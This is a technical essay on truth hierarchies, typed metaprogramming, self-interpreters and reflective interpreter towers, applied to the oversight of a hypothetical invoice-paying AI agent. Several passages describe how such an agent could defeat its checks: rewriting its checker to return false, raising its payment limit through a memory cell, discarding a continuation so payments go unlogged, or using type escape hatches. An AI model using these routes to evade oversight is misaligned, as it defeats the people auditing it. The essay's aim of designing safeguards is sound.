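L never gets a value. Its value at any stage depends on whether "true" holds of L at that stage. At stage 0 that is undefined, so L is undefined, which leaves "true" undefined for L at stage 1, and so on. L is still undefined at ω, which combines the earlier stages, because none of them has a value for L. We can't force a value by declaring L true at the start, because L then comes out false and we have to withdraw the declaration at the next stage.

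The sentence "This sentence is true" also never gets a value, but if we start by declaring it true or false, it keeps that value. Kripke calls a sentence "paradoxical" only if, like L, it has no value in any fixed point.

As a result, the construction can make two components' endorsements of each other false, but never true. Suppose the agent says that everything the overseer says is true, and the overseer says the same of the agent. If one of the overseer's other statements is false, the agent's endorsement is false at stage 1, and the overseer's is false at stage 2. If all their other statements are true, neither endorsement gets a value, because each depends on the other's value. In that case, a designer could declare both endorsements true at the start, but declaring both false would be just as consistent.

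A program could carry out the whole construction for a day's log of reports if it can check the basic facts and each report refers only to those facts and to other reports in the log. Every pass except the last settles at least one more report, so the program needs at most one more pass than there are reports. For the full language of arithmetic, the construction continues to the first ordinal that no program can describe.

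### Gaps and the return of the metalanguage

Kripke's approach gives up the guarantee that every grammatical sentence is safe, along with some laws of logic. "L or not L" and "If L, then L" have no value because their parts have none. If L is in the log, "Every report is either true or not true" has no value either.

One repair, which Kripke also considers, is Bas van Fraassen's method of *supervaluations*. It counts a sentence as true if it comes out true under every way of filling in the gaps. "L or not L" is then true, although neither half is. But an agent that reasons from stored axioms cannot fully capture this notion of truth. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (Dopico, Nicolai and Stern, 2025) explains that no axioms pick out exactly the fixed points of the supervaluation method, even if we hold the interpretation of arithmetic fixed, while suitable axioms exist for Kleene's rules.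 The paper also identifies errors in Stern's earlier attempt at a simpler substitute and proposes two replacements. One loses the principle that a general claim is true if all its instances are, and the other can count a disjunction as true without reason.

The most serious limit concerns the liar sentence, L. Anyone who follows the construction can see that L never becomes true, but the language cannot express this, because "L is not true" is L, and L has no truth value. We have to state it in a metalanguage, and Kripke admits that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

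Kripke also considers closing the gaps after reaching the fixed point, by making "true" false of every sentence it does not already apply to. "L is not true" then becomes true. But this sentence is L, so L is now true even though "true" does not apply to it. The predicate still describes the language as it was before the gaps were closed, so truth in the new language requires another predicate.

The problem would also arise in the audit. Suppose the company lets its components label as "unsettled" any report to which the construction gives no value. A component could then file the report "This report is either false or unsettled". If the report is true, it is false or unsettled. If it is false or unsettled, it is true, because that is what it states. The company can avoid this by keeping the label in a separate log that no report may mention, which amounts to adding a level.

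Gaifman (1992) offers a way to say that the liar is not true without changing languages. Gaifman assigns truth values to each occurrence of a sentence. If "The sentence on line 1 is not true" is written on both line 1 and line 2, the occurrence on line 1 is neither true nor false, and the one on line 2 is true. The drawback is that two copies of the same sentence can differ in truth value even though they contain no ambiguous words.

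### How much each level adds

Logicians can measure some of what a levelled language loses by checking which theorems of arithmetic a theory of truth can prove. They usually start from *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and add a truth predicate for its sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), if the only axioms added for this predicate are the instances of schema T, the theory proves no new theorems of arithmetic. It cannot even prove that for every sentence of arithmetic, either it or its negation is true.

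*Compositional* axioms do better. They state, for all sentences of arithmetic at once, that a negation is true when the original sentence is not, that a conjunction is true when both its parts are, that a general claim is true when all its instances are, and so on. With these axioms, the theory can reason as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
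3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA does not prove it, and PA is consistent.

PA cannot prove its own consistency, so one level of truth has added a new theorem of arithmetic. Line 3 is essential, because the compositional axioms add no new theorems of arithmetic if the theory permits induction only for statements that don't contain the truth predicate. Cezary Cieśliński, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło proved in 2024 that one small addition makes up for the missing induction, namely the principle that a true disjunction of any finite length has at least one true part. These results depend on the base theory. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) argues that copying the arithmetical theory with limited induction over to set theory produces a theory much stronger than the proper set-theoretic counterpart.

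Adding a second truth predicate, T₂, with compositional axioms for sentences that contain T₁, lets the theory prove that everything provable with one level is true. *Ramified truth* extends this construction through the ordinals. *Tarskian Theories of Krivine's Classical Realisability* (2025) gives the general definition: for a given ordinal γ, there is one truth predicate for each ordinal below γ, and each has compositional axioms for sentences whose truth predicates are all indexed by smaller ordinals.

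This scale also measures theories with a single truth predicate:

| Theory | Strength in arithmetic |
|---|---|
| PA with the typed instances of schema T | The same as PA |
| PA with typed compositional truth and full induction | One level of ramified truth |
| Friedman–Sheard theory (FS) | All finite levels |
| Kripke–Feferman theory (KF) | All levels below ε₀ |
| Feferman's extension of KF | All levels below Γ₀, a much larger ordinal |

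FS applies the compositional axioms to all sentences, including those about truth. It also lets us infer "φ is true" from a proof of φ, and φ from a proof of "φ is true". *Development Processes* (2025) notes that FS proves schema T for the sentences that could have been given levels, and describes this as an explanation of the liar paradox. But for some property, FS proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, and also that some number does not have it. Still, every theorem of FS that doesn't mention truth is correct.

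KF, Solomon Feferman's axiomatisation of Kripke's fixed points, has one truth predicate and thirteen axioms about it. Feferman proved in 1991 that KF is exactly as strong as ramified truth with a level for every ordinal below ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal beyond the series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Kripke showed how to begin recovering these levels by defining T₁ as "true and free of the word 'true'", T₂ as "true and containing 'true' only as part of T₁", and so on. Induction in KF extends such definitions to every ordinal below ε₀, but not to ε₀ itself.

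So a hierarchy with five levels proves less arithmetic than KF, but one that continues far enough proves just as much. This difference would not affect the invoice agent, because it concerns theorems about the consistency of strong theories, not questions about payments. Losing the sentences without a level matters more in practice, and adding levels does not recover them.

### One truth predicate or many

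Kripke objects that English has one word "true", not a series of them. One answer, which Tyler Burge proposed in 1979, is that context supplies the level, so "true" applies to different sentences in different contexts. Glanzberg (2004), in *A Contextual-Hierarchical Approach to Truth and the Liar Paradox*, also appeals to context but doubts that the word "true" contains a hidden number for its level. "Small" does have a hidden standard of comparison, which shows up in sentences like "Most species have members that are small for that species", but "true" does not behave this way.

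Glanzberg finds the context-dependence in a hidden claim about propositions, the contents that sentences express. Let L be the sentence "L expresses no true proposition":

1. If L expressed a proposition, that proposition would be true exactly if it were not true. So L expresses no proposition.
2. It follows that L expresses no true proposition, which is L itself.
3. We have now proved L, so L is true and does express a proposition.

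Lines 1 and 3 appear to contradict each other, but Glanzberg holds that both are correct because the range of available propositions grows between them. Similarly, "Everything was destroyed by the fire" usually covers only the contents of one building. But someone who says this has a building in mind, whereas nobody who reasons about L means to leave out any propositions. Glanzberg therefore calls the shift "extraordinary", and much of the evidence for it is the paradox itself.

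In the 2012 paper, Glanzberg builds each level from a complete Kripke construction. Nixon and Dean can accuse each other within a single level, and a new level appears only when someone reflects on how the old one treats the liar. The old truth predicate then becomes an ordinary predicate, and the construction starts again with a wider truth predicate, which can be used to say that the old one did not hold of L. This makes the dispute with Kripke much narrower. Both accept that the facts determine a statement's level and that one has to step outside the language to describe the liar, but Glanzberg adds that this stepping outside never ends.

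Glanzberg's *Truth, reflection, and hierarchies* compares truth with mathematical proof to argue that a hierarchy of truth predicates need not split truth into many concepts. No single formal theory captures everything we would accept as a proof in arithmetic, and we can always strengthen a theory by adding the claim that it is sound. Yet few people conclude that there are many concepts of proof. The comparison is imperfect, as the 2012 paper concedes, because arithmetic can define each of these proof predicates, while a Tarskian truth predicate requires a new language.

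The *Super-Liar*, a sentence that denies its own truth at every level or in every context, is harder for defenders of levels to answer. *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth* argues that Burge's theory has trouble with it. Defenders usually deny that any sentence can refer to all levels at once, but the theory of levels itself seems to do so. Glanzberg accepts that we can never state a complete theory of truth, but replies that existing non-hierarchical theories are also incomplete.

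Those theories have their own problems. Feferman wanted to use one predicate to make explicit everything we implicitly accept in accepting a theory like PA. But if we add to KF the common axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true, it proves both L and "L is not true". An agent that reasoned with it would assert L and deny that L is true. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) describes this mismatch as a reason to doubt KF. A variant called PKF avoids it by using Kleene's logic throughout, but proves fewer theorems of arithmetic, even though it restricts logic only for sentences about truth. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) avoids this weakness by matching the strength of KF in a different non-classical logic called HYPE.

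Hartry Field keeps φ and "φ is true" interchangeable, and adds a new "if" to make up for the weak one in Kleene's logic. In his theory, "If L, then L" holds even though "L or not L" does not. But Dopico and colleagues note that for this theory too, no axioms can pick out exactly the intended interpretations of "true".

Graham Priest accepts that L is both true and not true, and uses a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The invoice agent could then believe L and its negation without deriving permission to pay a 40,000-euro invoice. However, it could not always infer "R2 applies" from "R1 or R2 applies" and "R1 does not apply", because R1 might both apply and not apply. Priest allows such inferences by default where there is no contradiction, so the agent would need a way to tell whether there is one.

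Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, proves the consistency of a theory with a single truth predicate, which satisfies schema T and can apply to sentences about truth. Weaver does not assume that every grammatical sentence is meaningful, and reasons about meaningfulness in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Although the theory has only one truth predicate, Weaver takes the liar paradox to show that classical truth can always be extended.

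A designer can treat rules and reports differently. The company writes R1 to R5 in advance and wants a guarantee that they are free of paradox, so fixed levels suit these rules. Neither the payer nor the checker can foresee what the other will file, so Kripke's stages work better for their reports. Any report that never gets a value would go to the finance manager.

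## Typed languages for programs that inspect programs

A compiler can enforce levels before a program runs. In a typed language, every expression has a *type*, which limits how a program can use it. For example, `500` has type Number, and a function that tests whether an amount is under the invoice agent's limit has type Number → Bool, where Bool is the type of true and false. The compiler rejects a program whose types don't fit together, such as one that compares an amount with a supplier's name. If types also record levels, the compiler can reject a program that mixes levels, much as the parser rejected a rule in which "binds" had the wrong subscript.

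### Universes and Girard's paradox

In many typed languages a function can take a type as an argument, so types need types too. The simplest approach is to have one type, Type, that contains every type, including itself. The logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory like this in 1971, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that it was inconsistent.

Girard's paradox concerns orderings. An ordering is *well-founded* if no sequence in it descends forever. The whole numbers from 0 up are well-founded in their usual order, but the negative numbers are not.

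1. If Type contains itself, there is a type of all well-founded orderings, on any type whatsoever.
2. We can rank these orderings by size. One is smaller than another if it fits inside the part of the other that lies below some element. This ranking, Ω, is itself well-founded.
3. So Ω is one of the orderings that it ranks. Every ordering W fits inside the part of Ω below W, so every ordering is smaller than Ω, including Ω.
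4. We can therefore move down from Ω to Ω forever, although Ω is well-founded.

In type theory a proof is a kind of program, and a statement is the type of its proofs. The contradiction therefore becomes a program of type Empty, which should have no values. Anyone can use this program to "prove" any statement. The program also never finishes, which can make the compiler run forever, because the compiler sometimes has to run parts of a program to check whether two types are equal.

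The usual repair is a series of *universes*. Number belongs to Ty₀, Ty₀ belongs to Ty₁, Ty₁ belongs to Ty₂, and so on. The type of all orderings on types in Ty₀ then belongs to Ty₁, so Ω is not among the orderings it ranks. This is close to Tarski's solution, with universes in place of languages.

### Code as a typed value

Universes don't distinguish a rule that is running from a quotation of it. For that, Rowan Davies and Frank Pfenning introduced a type for code in 1996, written □A and called a *box type*. If `3 + 2` has type Number, then `box (3 + 2)` has type □Number. A program can then use code in three ways:

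- □(A → B) → □A → □B: combine the code of a function with the code of an argument.
- □A → A: run the code.
- □A → □□A: quote the code again.

The box (□) comes from modal logic, where we read it as "my rules guarantee that". Running code corresponds to factivity, and quoting a complete program corresponds to necessitation. There is no general way to get from A to □A, because a function that a program receives while running may no longer have text to quote.

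This system can build and run code but can't take it apart, so an agent could find out what a quoted rule does only by running it.

### Layers 0 and 1

Hu and Pientka (2023), in *Layered Modal Type Theories*, make code inspectable by adding numbered layers. Their basic theory has two, which match the object level and metalevel of a rulebook:

- *Layer 0* holds code. Nothing computes there, and two pieces of code are equal only if they are written the same way.
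- *Layer 1* holds computation. Programs at this layer can build code, run it and inspect it.

The quotation rule connects the layers. If `t` has type A at layer 0, then `box t` has type □A at layer 1. Layer 0 has no box types, so □Number is a valid type at layer 1, but □□Number is not valid anywhere, because its inner box would have to be at layer 0. A program that handles code therefore cannot itself be quoted, which rules out the third operation in the list above.

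Suppose a layer-1 function takes two pieces of code and joins them with a plus sign. Given `box (3 + 2)` and `box (1 + 4)`, it returns `box ((3 + 2) + (1 + 4))`. This is a different value from `box 10`, although both produce 10 when run. An inspector needs this distinction to see how a rule is written.

Programs inspect code by *pattern matching*. The program lists the possible forms of a piece of code, with an instruction for each, and the compiler requires the list to be complete. An earlier language, Mœbius, had no such check, so a program could get stuck on code that fitted none of its cases. Hu and Pientka also had to handle code that isn't available yet, represented by a variable such as `u`. Testing whether `u` is a function call might give different answers before and after the code arrives, so their theory delays the match until it does.

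Hu and Pientka defend the two-layer limit on practical grounds. The macro systems of C and Rust have the same limit and also require a separate language for macros. In the layered theory, anything valid at layer 0 is also valid at layer 1, so a programmer can run a function in one place and quote it in another.

### The four layers of DeLaM

The 2023 theory has no recursion on code. Its programs can look only as far into a rule as the programmer has written out patterns, so a long enough rule would defeat any checker. Hu and Pientka (2024), in *DELAM*, remove this limit and replace the simple core language with Martin-Löf type theory, in which types can depend on values. Their new theory, DeLaM, has four layers:

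| Layer | Contents | Can it compute? | Can it inspect code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Variables only | No | No |
| C | Code written in Martin-Löf type theory | No | No |
| D | Programs in Martin-Löf type theory | Yes | No |
| M | Programs with metaprogramming added | Yes | Yes |

Layer V exists because recursion through a piece of code eventually reaches single variables. Layer D exists because the compiler has to compute some types. For example, it should treat "list of 2 + 2 payments" as the same type as "list of 4 payments", so it has to work out the sum. If a piece of code at layer C has this type, the compiler must compute the type but leave the code exactly as written. DeLaM therefore puts the types of code at layer D.

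Only one of the four layers, M, can inspect code, and the code it inspects comes from the core language. Hu and Pientka prove that DeLaM is consistent and that its compiler can always determine whether two types are equal.

### A checker that cannot check itself

Suppose the company wants to know whether any payment rule mentions `delete_log`, an action that erases the payment log. In simplified pseudocode, with `Code(A)` for □A and `quote` for `box`, a DeLaM-style checker at layer M could look like this:

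```
mentions_delete : Code(A) → Bool      -- for any core type A

mentions_delete(c) = match c with
    delete_log           =>  true
    any other name       =>  false
    f(x)                 =>  mentions_delete(f) or mentions_delete(x)
    function(x) body     =>  mentions_delete(body)
```

A call with several arguments counts as a series of calls with one argument each. Here are two uses:

```
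rule = quote( function(i) if_small(i, pay(i), delete_log(i)) )

mentions_delete(rule)                      -- true
mentions_delete(quote(mentions_delete))    -- does not compile
```

In the first, the checker strips off `function(i)`, splits the body into smaller and smaller calls, and finds `delete_log`. The checker never runs the rule, so the log isn't deleted.

The second fails at the word `quote`, where the compiler reports an error, so the call never takes place. The compiler accepts a quotation only if it can give its contents a type at layer C. But `mentions_delete` has type Code(A) → Bool, and no type at layer C contains `Code`. Pasting the checker's full definition between the brackets would not help, because the definition uses `match` on code, which exists only at layer M.

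A programmer could still put the checker's text in an ordinary string and search it for "delete_log", which would find a match in the first line of the pattern. The types restrict code that a program can both read and run. A string doesn't need this restriction unless the language also has a function that compiles and runs strings.

The checker examines only the rule's own text. It returns true for a rule that mentions `delete_log` in a branch that can never run. It returns false for a rule that calls `tidy_up`, even if `tidy_up` deletes the log. The layered theories help somewhat, because the type of a piece of code can list the outside names it depends on. If the designer supplies `pay` and `if_small` from outside and leaves `delete_log` off the list, the compiler rejects any rule that uses `delete_log`, and no checker is needed. The designer still has to know what each listed function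 does.

### Inspection stops at the top

Someone may want to inspect the checker too, which a third layer would allow. Hu and Pientka published a version with any fixed number of layers in January 2025. Its box types record both the layer of the program that handles the code and the lower layer that the code comes from. With three layers, a program at layer 2 can inspect `mentions_delete`, but nothing in the language can inspect the program at layer 2. The designer has to decide which person or outside tool will inspect that program.

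Removing the upper limit restores Davies and Pfenning's original system, in which boxes can nest to any depth. Quoted code may then run and match other code, and Hu and Pientka consider such a theory's behaviour extremely hard to control. Mœbius allows inspection at every depth, but there is no proof that its programs terminate.

Typed languages also have trouble with "for all levels". DeLaM allows a function that returns its argument unchanged for every universe level ℓ and every type in Ty_ℓ. The function's type can't belong to any numbered universe, since it ranges over all of them, so DeLaM assigns it to a level ω, which only the compiler uses and no programmer can write. Such a function may exist only at layer M, so no program can quote it or pass it to another function as an argument. The quantifier over universes is therefore a special construction with fewer uses than "for all numbers".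 Tarski's grammar was stricter still, since it had no variable for the subscript of a truth predicate.

### Code that a program can replace

An agent that revises its rules also needs memory it can overwrite, which Hu and Pientka's theories lack. *Contextual MetaML* (Yin, Murawski and Ong, 2026) adds such memory and general recursion to a language with two layers.

MetaOCaml, an established language for generating programs, lets a program save the code `x` in memory while it is still building a function with a parameter `x`. If the program later runs that code by itself, `x` has no value, and MetaOCaml detects the error only at run time. In Contextual MetaML, the type of the saved code records that it needs an `x`, and the compiler rejects any attempt to run it without one.

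These types do not stop the agent from revising its rules. Suppose a memory cell called `current_rule` holds the code of the payment rule. A layer-1 program with access to the cell can replace "under 500" with "under 50,000", because both versions have the same type. Code at layer 0 is more restricted, since the cell's type contains a box and layer 0 has no such types. But a layer-1 program can give layer-0 code a function that takes no input, returns no result, and can overwrite the cell when called. The function's type doesn't reveal the overwrite, because it describes only the input and the result.

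Contextual MetaML also gives up pattern matching on code, because Yin and colleagues wanted to prove that an optimised program behaves exactly like the original. If other programs can inspect code, they can tell `box (1 + 1)` from `box 2`, so any change to a piece of code can be detected. *Contextual Metaprogramming for Session Types* (2026), which brings typed code to communicating programs, leaves pattern matching to future work. *Compiling Environment Classifiers to Contextual Modal Types* (2026) connects box types to another method of tracking variables in generated code. An agent that inspects its rules and then replaces them would need both pattern matching and mutable memory, and so far each of these theories has provided only one.

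### Self-interpreters

A *self-interpreter* is a program that can run every program in its own language. Researchers long believed that no language whose programs all terminate could have one. Such languages matter because a checker that runs forever is useless, and because termination usually keeps a type theory consistent.

The belief came from a short proof about functions on numbers. Suppose that u(x, y) runs the program with code x on input y, and always terminates:

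1. Define p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This always terminates too, so it has a code, k.
2. Running p on its own code gives p(k) = u(k, k) + 1, by definition.
3. But u(k, k) is the result of running p on k, so it equals p(k).
4. Therefore p(k) = p(k) + 1, which is impossible.

In the late 1980s, Pfenning and Lee asked in *LEAP* how close a typed language could come to interpreting itself. They were partly following the reflective tower of 3-Lisp, which has no static types. They worked with a family of languages in which every program terminates. In F2, functions can take types as arguments. In F3, they can also take functions from types to types, and each later language goes one step further. F-omega combines them all.

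Pfenning and Lee managed to represent F2 programs in F3, but not in F2, because a program of type B may apply a function of type A → B to an argument of type A, where A could be any type. To represent the whole program, they needed a function that assigns a type of code to every type, and F3 allows programs to range over such functions. In general, they represented each language in the next one up. To represent all of F-omega, they had to add definitions that F-omega lacks. The resulting language, Pure LEAP, could interpret F-omega but could not represent those extra definitions, so they answered "Almost" to the question of whether a typed language can interpret itself.

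Each typed language seemed to need a more expressive one to represent it. Brown and Palsberg (2015), in *Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, showed that System U, a typed language, can represent itself. But System U is inconsistent by Girard's paradox, and some of its programs never terminate.

A year later, in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) constructed a self-interpreter for F-omega, a consistent language whose programs all terminate. They gave the code of a program of type A the type Exp(A), and their interpreter, `unquote`, turns that code back into a program of type A.

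This breaks the proof at step 1. When all codes are numbers, u(x, x) always makes sense. In F-omega, the corresponding expression is `unquote(x)(x)`, which decodes x into a function and then applies that function to x. If x has type Exp(A → B), the function accepts only inputs of type A, so A would have to be Exp(A → B), a type that contains itself. F-omega permits some kinds of self-application, but *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) explains that nothing guarantees this expression has a type.

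Ding and Zhang show that the barrier returns for practical interpreters, which receive a program as text, check its types themselves and print an error if the check fails. Quoted programs then all have the same type, as they did when they were numbers, so the original proof applies again. F-omega therefore cannot have an interpreter of this kind. If the invoice agent is written in a terminating language and receives new rules as text, it can't check and run every program in that language. It can check and run every program in a suitable smaller language, which is another reason to keep rules at a lower level.

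How much Brown and Palsberg achieved depends on what counts as an interpreter. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that their definition also admits a trivial interpreter in almost any terminating language with numbers and pairs. Bauer calls this an abuse of the definition and says that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks. In the trivial version, the code of a program is essentially a number that describes the program, paired with a value to return. András Kovács notes in a comment that nothing inside the language shows that such a pair came from quoting a program. This would be a serious defect for an agent, because the number could describe a harmless rule while the value was a different rule.

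### Running code and proving things about it

Since `unquote` works for every type, it has type Exp(Empty) → Empty. Read as a statement, this type seems to mean that if the language contained a proof of a contradiction, there would be a contradiction. That sounds like a proof of the language's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem should prevent. Dan Doel raises this puzzle in the comments on Bauer's post.

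The answer seems to be that `unquote` accepts only values that already have type Exp(Empty). A consistency proof must show that no string of symbols is a valid program of type Empty, but `unquote` needs no argument about strings. In Bauer's version, `unquote` just returns the second half of a pair.

The invoice agent could therefore have a good interpreter for its rules and still know little about them. It can run a quoted rule on a 180-euro invoice and see that the rule pays. But it has to reason about all invoices to conclude that the rule never pays more than 500 euros, and about all rules to conclude that no acceptable rule does.

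### The compiler and the runtime

All of these guarantees depend on the running program being the one the compiler checked. An agent that can write to the compiled file or the running program's memory can ignore the types. An agent can also ignore them if its language has an escape hatch, such as OCaml's `Obj.magic`, which makes the compiler treat a value as having any type the programmer chooses.

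The compiler can also make mistakes, including when it quotes a program. *Misquoted No More* (2026) addresses this in F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, by checking each quotation against the original program instead of trusting the tool that produced it. For simply typed programs, a machine-checked proof then shows that compilation preserves a strong class of security properties, even when the compiled program runs alongside hostile code.

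A correct compiler is still not enough if the agent can edit the source and compile it again. This version of the checker has the right type:

```
mentions_delete(c) = false
```

The compiler accepts it, and from then on every rule passes. The checker's source, the compiler and the runtime must all be kept where the agent has no write access.

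## Reflective towers and how to guard them

Typed metalanguages let a program take quoted code apart but give it no access to the interpreter or compiler that runs the program. 3-Lisp, a Lisp dialect from Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, does give this access. In the middle of a computation, a 3-Lisp program can get a description of its interpreter's current state and change what the interpreter does next.

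### A tower of interpreters

Lisp programmers had long written *metacircular* interpreters, Lisp interpreters written in Lisp. A program gains little from inspecting one, because a different interpreter is running the program. The metacircular interpreter doesn't contain the current values of the program's variables, and editing it doesn't affect the program. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith compares a reflective program to someone who capsizes a canoe and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when the canoe capsized, and any better plan has to change how they paddle afterwards. Smith calls this two-way link between description and behavior a *causal connection*.

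In 3-Lisp's reflective tower, the user's program is at level 0, a metacircular interpreter at level 1 runs it, a second copy of the interpreter at level 2 runs the first, and so on without end. All the copies have the same code, but each has its own state, mainly an *environment* and a *continuation*. The environment records the values of variables. The continuation is whatever remains to be done with the result of the current expression. For example, while an interpreter works out 2 × 3 in 100 + (2 × 3), the continuation is to add 100 to the result and continue with the rest of the program.

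A *reflective procedure* runs one level above the code that calls it. One of Smith's examples checks whether a variable has a value. In simplified notation:

```
(define bound
  (lambda reflect ((name) environment continuation)
    (if (defined-in name environment)
        (continuation 'true)
        (continuation 'false))))
```

Suppose the invoice agent's program contains `(if (bound limit) limit 500)`, so that it falls back on 500 euros when nobody has set a limit. This happens:

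1. The level-1 interpreter reaches `(bound limit)` and looks up `bound`. For an ordinary procedure, it would next work out the value of `limit`, and stop with an error if there was none.
2. Because `bound` is reflective, the interpreter calls it as one of its own subroutines. It passes on three things it already holds: the unevaluated name `limit`, the environment, and the continuation, which is to take a truth value, choose between `limit` and 500, and carry on with the program.
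3. The body of `bound` runs at level 1, where all three are ordinary data. It searches the environment for the name.
4. It passes a quoted truth value to the continuation, and the level-0 program resumes.

`bound` only reads, but it receives everything it would need to interfere. Smith's procedure `quit` takes the same arguments and ignores the continuation, so the rest of the computation never runs. Suppose the agent's payment rule pays an invoice, calls a helper to format the supplier's name, and then logs the payment. If the helper is a reflective procedure, it can discard the continuation, and the rule never logs the payment. Smith notes that a reflective procedure has "complete access to all future processing" of the code below it.

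### Running an endless tower on a finite machine

Even an addition seems to need infinitely many steps in the tower, because each interpreter hands it to the interpreter above. Jim des Rivières, who worked with Smith on 3-Lisp at Xerox PARC, explained how to avoid this in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (1983). Almost all levels do the same thing. Level 1 runs the user's program, but every level above it normally runs only the interpreter's standard code. Des Rivières calls a level that runs only this code "boring".

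The *degree of introspection* of a program is the number of the highest level that is not boring. An ordinary program has degree 1. A program that calls `bound` has degree 2, because level 2 has to run the body of `bound`. A conventional Lisp implementation, G, can replace the whole tower for a program of degree 1. A program of degree n can run with n − 1 real copies of the interpreter between it and G.

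Nobody knows a program's degree in advance, so G can start by running the program directly and restart with one more copy whenever it meets something it can't handle. A better method is to construct the state that the extra copy would have had by now and continue from there. Des Rivières calls this shifting up. Each extra copy typically slows the program by orders of magnitude, so G should also shift down when the upper levels become boring again.

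Shifting down is risky because user code that has run at a higher level may have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb" there, which takes effect later. In general, it seems very hard to tell whether a level that looks boring will stay that way. 3-Lisp avoids the problem because Smith wrote its interpreter to keep no records of its own between steps. The interpreter passes everything on in the environment and the continuation, so an implementation can rebuild the state of a boring level whenever it needs to. According to Smith, the complete implementing program is about 50 lines long.

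3-Lisp defines its tower as having no top level, but on a real machine G is the top level because no 3-Lisp program can revise it.

Smith's account of the tower was itself reflective, so it helped only readers who already understood reflection. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) explained the tower using only ordinary functions and named the two movements between levels. *Reifying* turns the running computation (its expression, environment and continuation) into data one level up, and *reflecting* makes such data the running computation again.

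Their model represents each waiting interpreter by its continuation. A list of these continuations, which they call the *metacontinuation*, represents the tower above a program. Reifying takes the first continuation off the list and continues with it. Reflecting puts the current continuation on the list and starts a new interpreter below. The list is endless, but a function can produce each entry when a program first needs it.

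Wand and Friedman built a language called Brown on this model. A session starts at a level-0 prompt. Typing `(exit 'foo)` ends the level-0 interpreter and brings up a level-1 prompt, and another `exit` leads to level 2. But in one example, level 1 is partway through building a pair and needs two results from level 0. The first `exit` supplies the first half of the pair and returns the user to a level-0 prompt. Level 1 finishes the pair only after a second `exit`, and prints it, again at level 0. The user at the lower prompt sees no sign of this unfinished work until it changes what `exit` does.

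### Levels without protection

A level-0 program in a reflective tower can supply code that runs at level 1, where it controls level 0. The tower is therefore not stratified, and numbering its levels provides no protection. Its levels resemble those of Tarski's hierarchy, but a level-0 sentence in that hierarchy cannot mention level 1.

Later towers made revision even easier. In Black, which Kenichi Asai, Satoshi Matsuoka and Akinori Yonezawa described in 1996, the parts of the interpreter are ordinary variables one level up. The command `em` ("execute at metalevel") runs an expression at that level, and `set!` gives a variable a new value. Nada Amin has rebuilt the core of Black in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. In one version, *lean-green*, a program replaces the procedure that applies functions to their arguments with one that always returns 0, so `(+ 1 2)` then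 evaluates to 0. An invoice agent in such a tower could use a single assignment to change how all its rules work.

The designer can limit how much of the interpreter a program gets. Smith suggests a language in which `bound` would receive the environment but not the continuation, which it doesn't need. De Volder and Steyaert, in *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, point out that user code never altered the core of the interpreter in existing towers. They make this explicit by splitting each level into a fixed function and an adjustable table of keywords and the code that handles each. But the function checks the table first, so an entry for `if` would override the built-in `if` even though the function itself is fixed.

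Withholding part of the interpreter also prevents a program from reading it. A designer who wants reading without revising has to separate the two.

### Inspection as a separate permission

In Java, every object has a method called `getClass`, which gives access to a description of the object's class, methods and fields. Any code that holds the object can therefore inspect it. *Mirrors* (Bracha and Ungar, 2004) proposes removing such methods from ordinary objects. To inspect an object, a program must instead call a function, `reflect`, in a separate part of the system. The function returns a *mirror*, a second object whose methods describe the first. A program without access to `reflect` can use the object but can't inspect it through a mirror.

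Bracha and Ungar were mainly interested in making deployed programs smaller and in inspecting programs on other machines, but they mention security as a further benefit. An operator can add or remove the reflective part while the program is running. They also distinguish two ways of revising. *Self-modification* changes a program's own structure, for example by adding a method to a class. *Intercession*, in their narrower sense, changes what the language itself means, as replacing Black's function-applying procedure does. They compare several systems:

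| System | Inspection | Self-modification | Intercession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's standard reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Java's debugging interface (mirrors) | Yes | Limited | No |
| Strongtalk (mirrors) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self (mirrors) | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the table shows, some mirrors allow changes. In Self, a program can use a mirror to add a field to an object. A company that wants its invoice agent to read R1 to R5 without changing them has to provide mirrors that can return a rule's text, level and signature but have no method for replacing any of these. The company also should not assume that mirrors lack intercession, because Mostinckx, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2007) designed mirrors that support it.

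A Strongtalk program edits a copy of some code without affecting the running system, then installs all its edits in one step. This prevents half-finished changes from breaking the program and gives a designer one place to check each change.

Mirrors only restrict reflection if programs can't get the same access another way. Bracha and Ungar warn that programs can often find out an object's class by other means, such as a type test. Similarly, an agent with access to the file that holds its rules can read or rewrite them without a mirror.

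### The price of reading

Letting programs read code makes it harder to simplify that code safely, even if they can't change it. Programmers and compilers constantly replace one expression with another that does the same job, such as `(+ 1 1)` with `2`. Two expressions are *contextually equivalent* if swapping one for the other never changes what any complete program does. Some dialects of Lisp have *fexprs*, procedures that receive the text of their arguments instead of their values, as `bound` received the name `limit`. A fexpr can return "yes" when its argument is the text `2` and "no" otherwise, so `(+ 1 1)` and `2` are not equivalent in a language with such a fexpr. Contextual MetaML leaves out pattern matching on code to avoid this problem.

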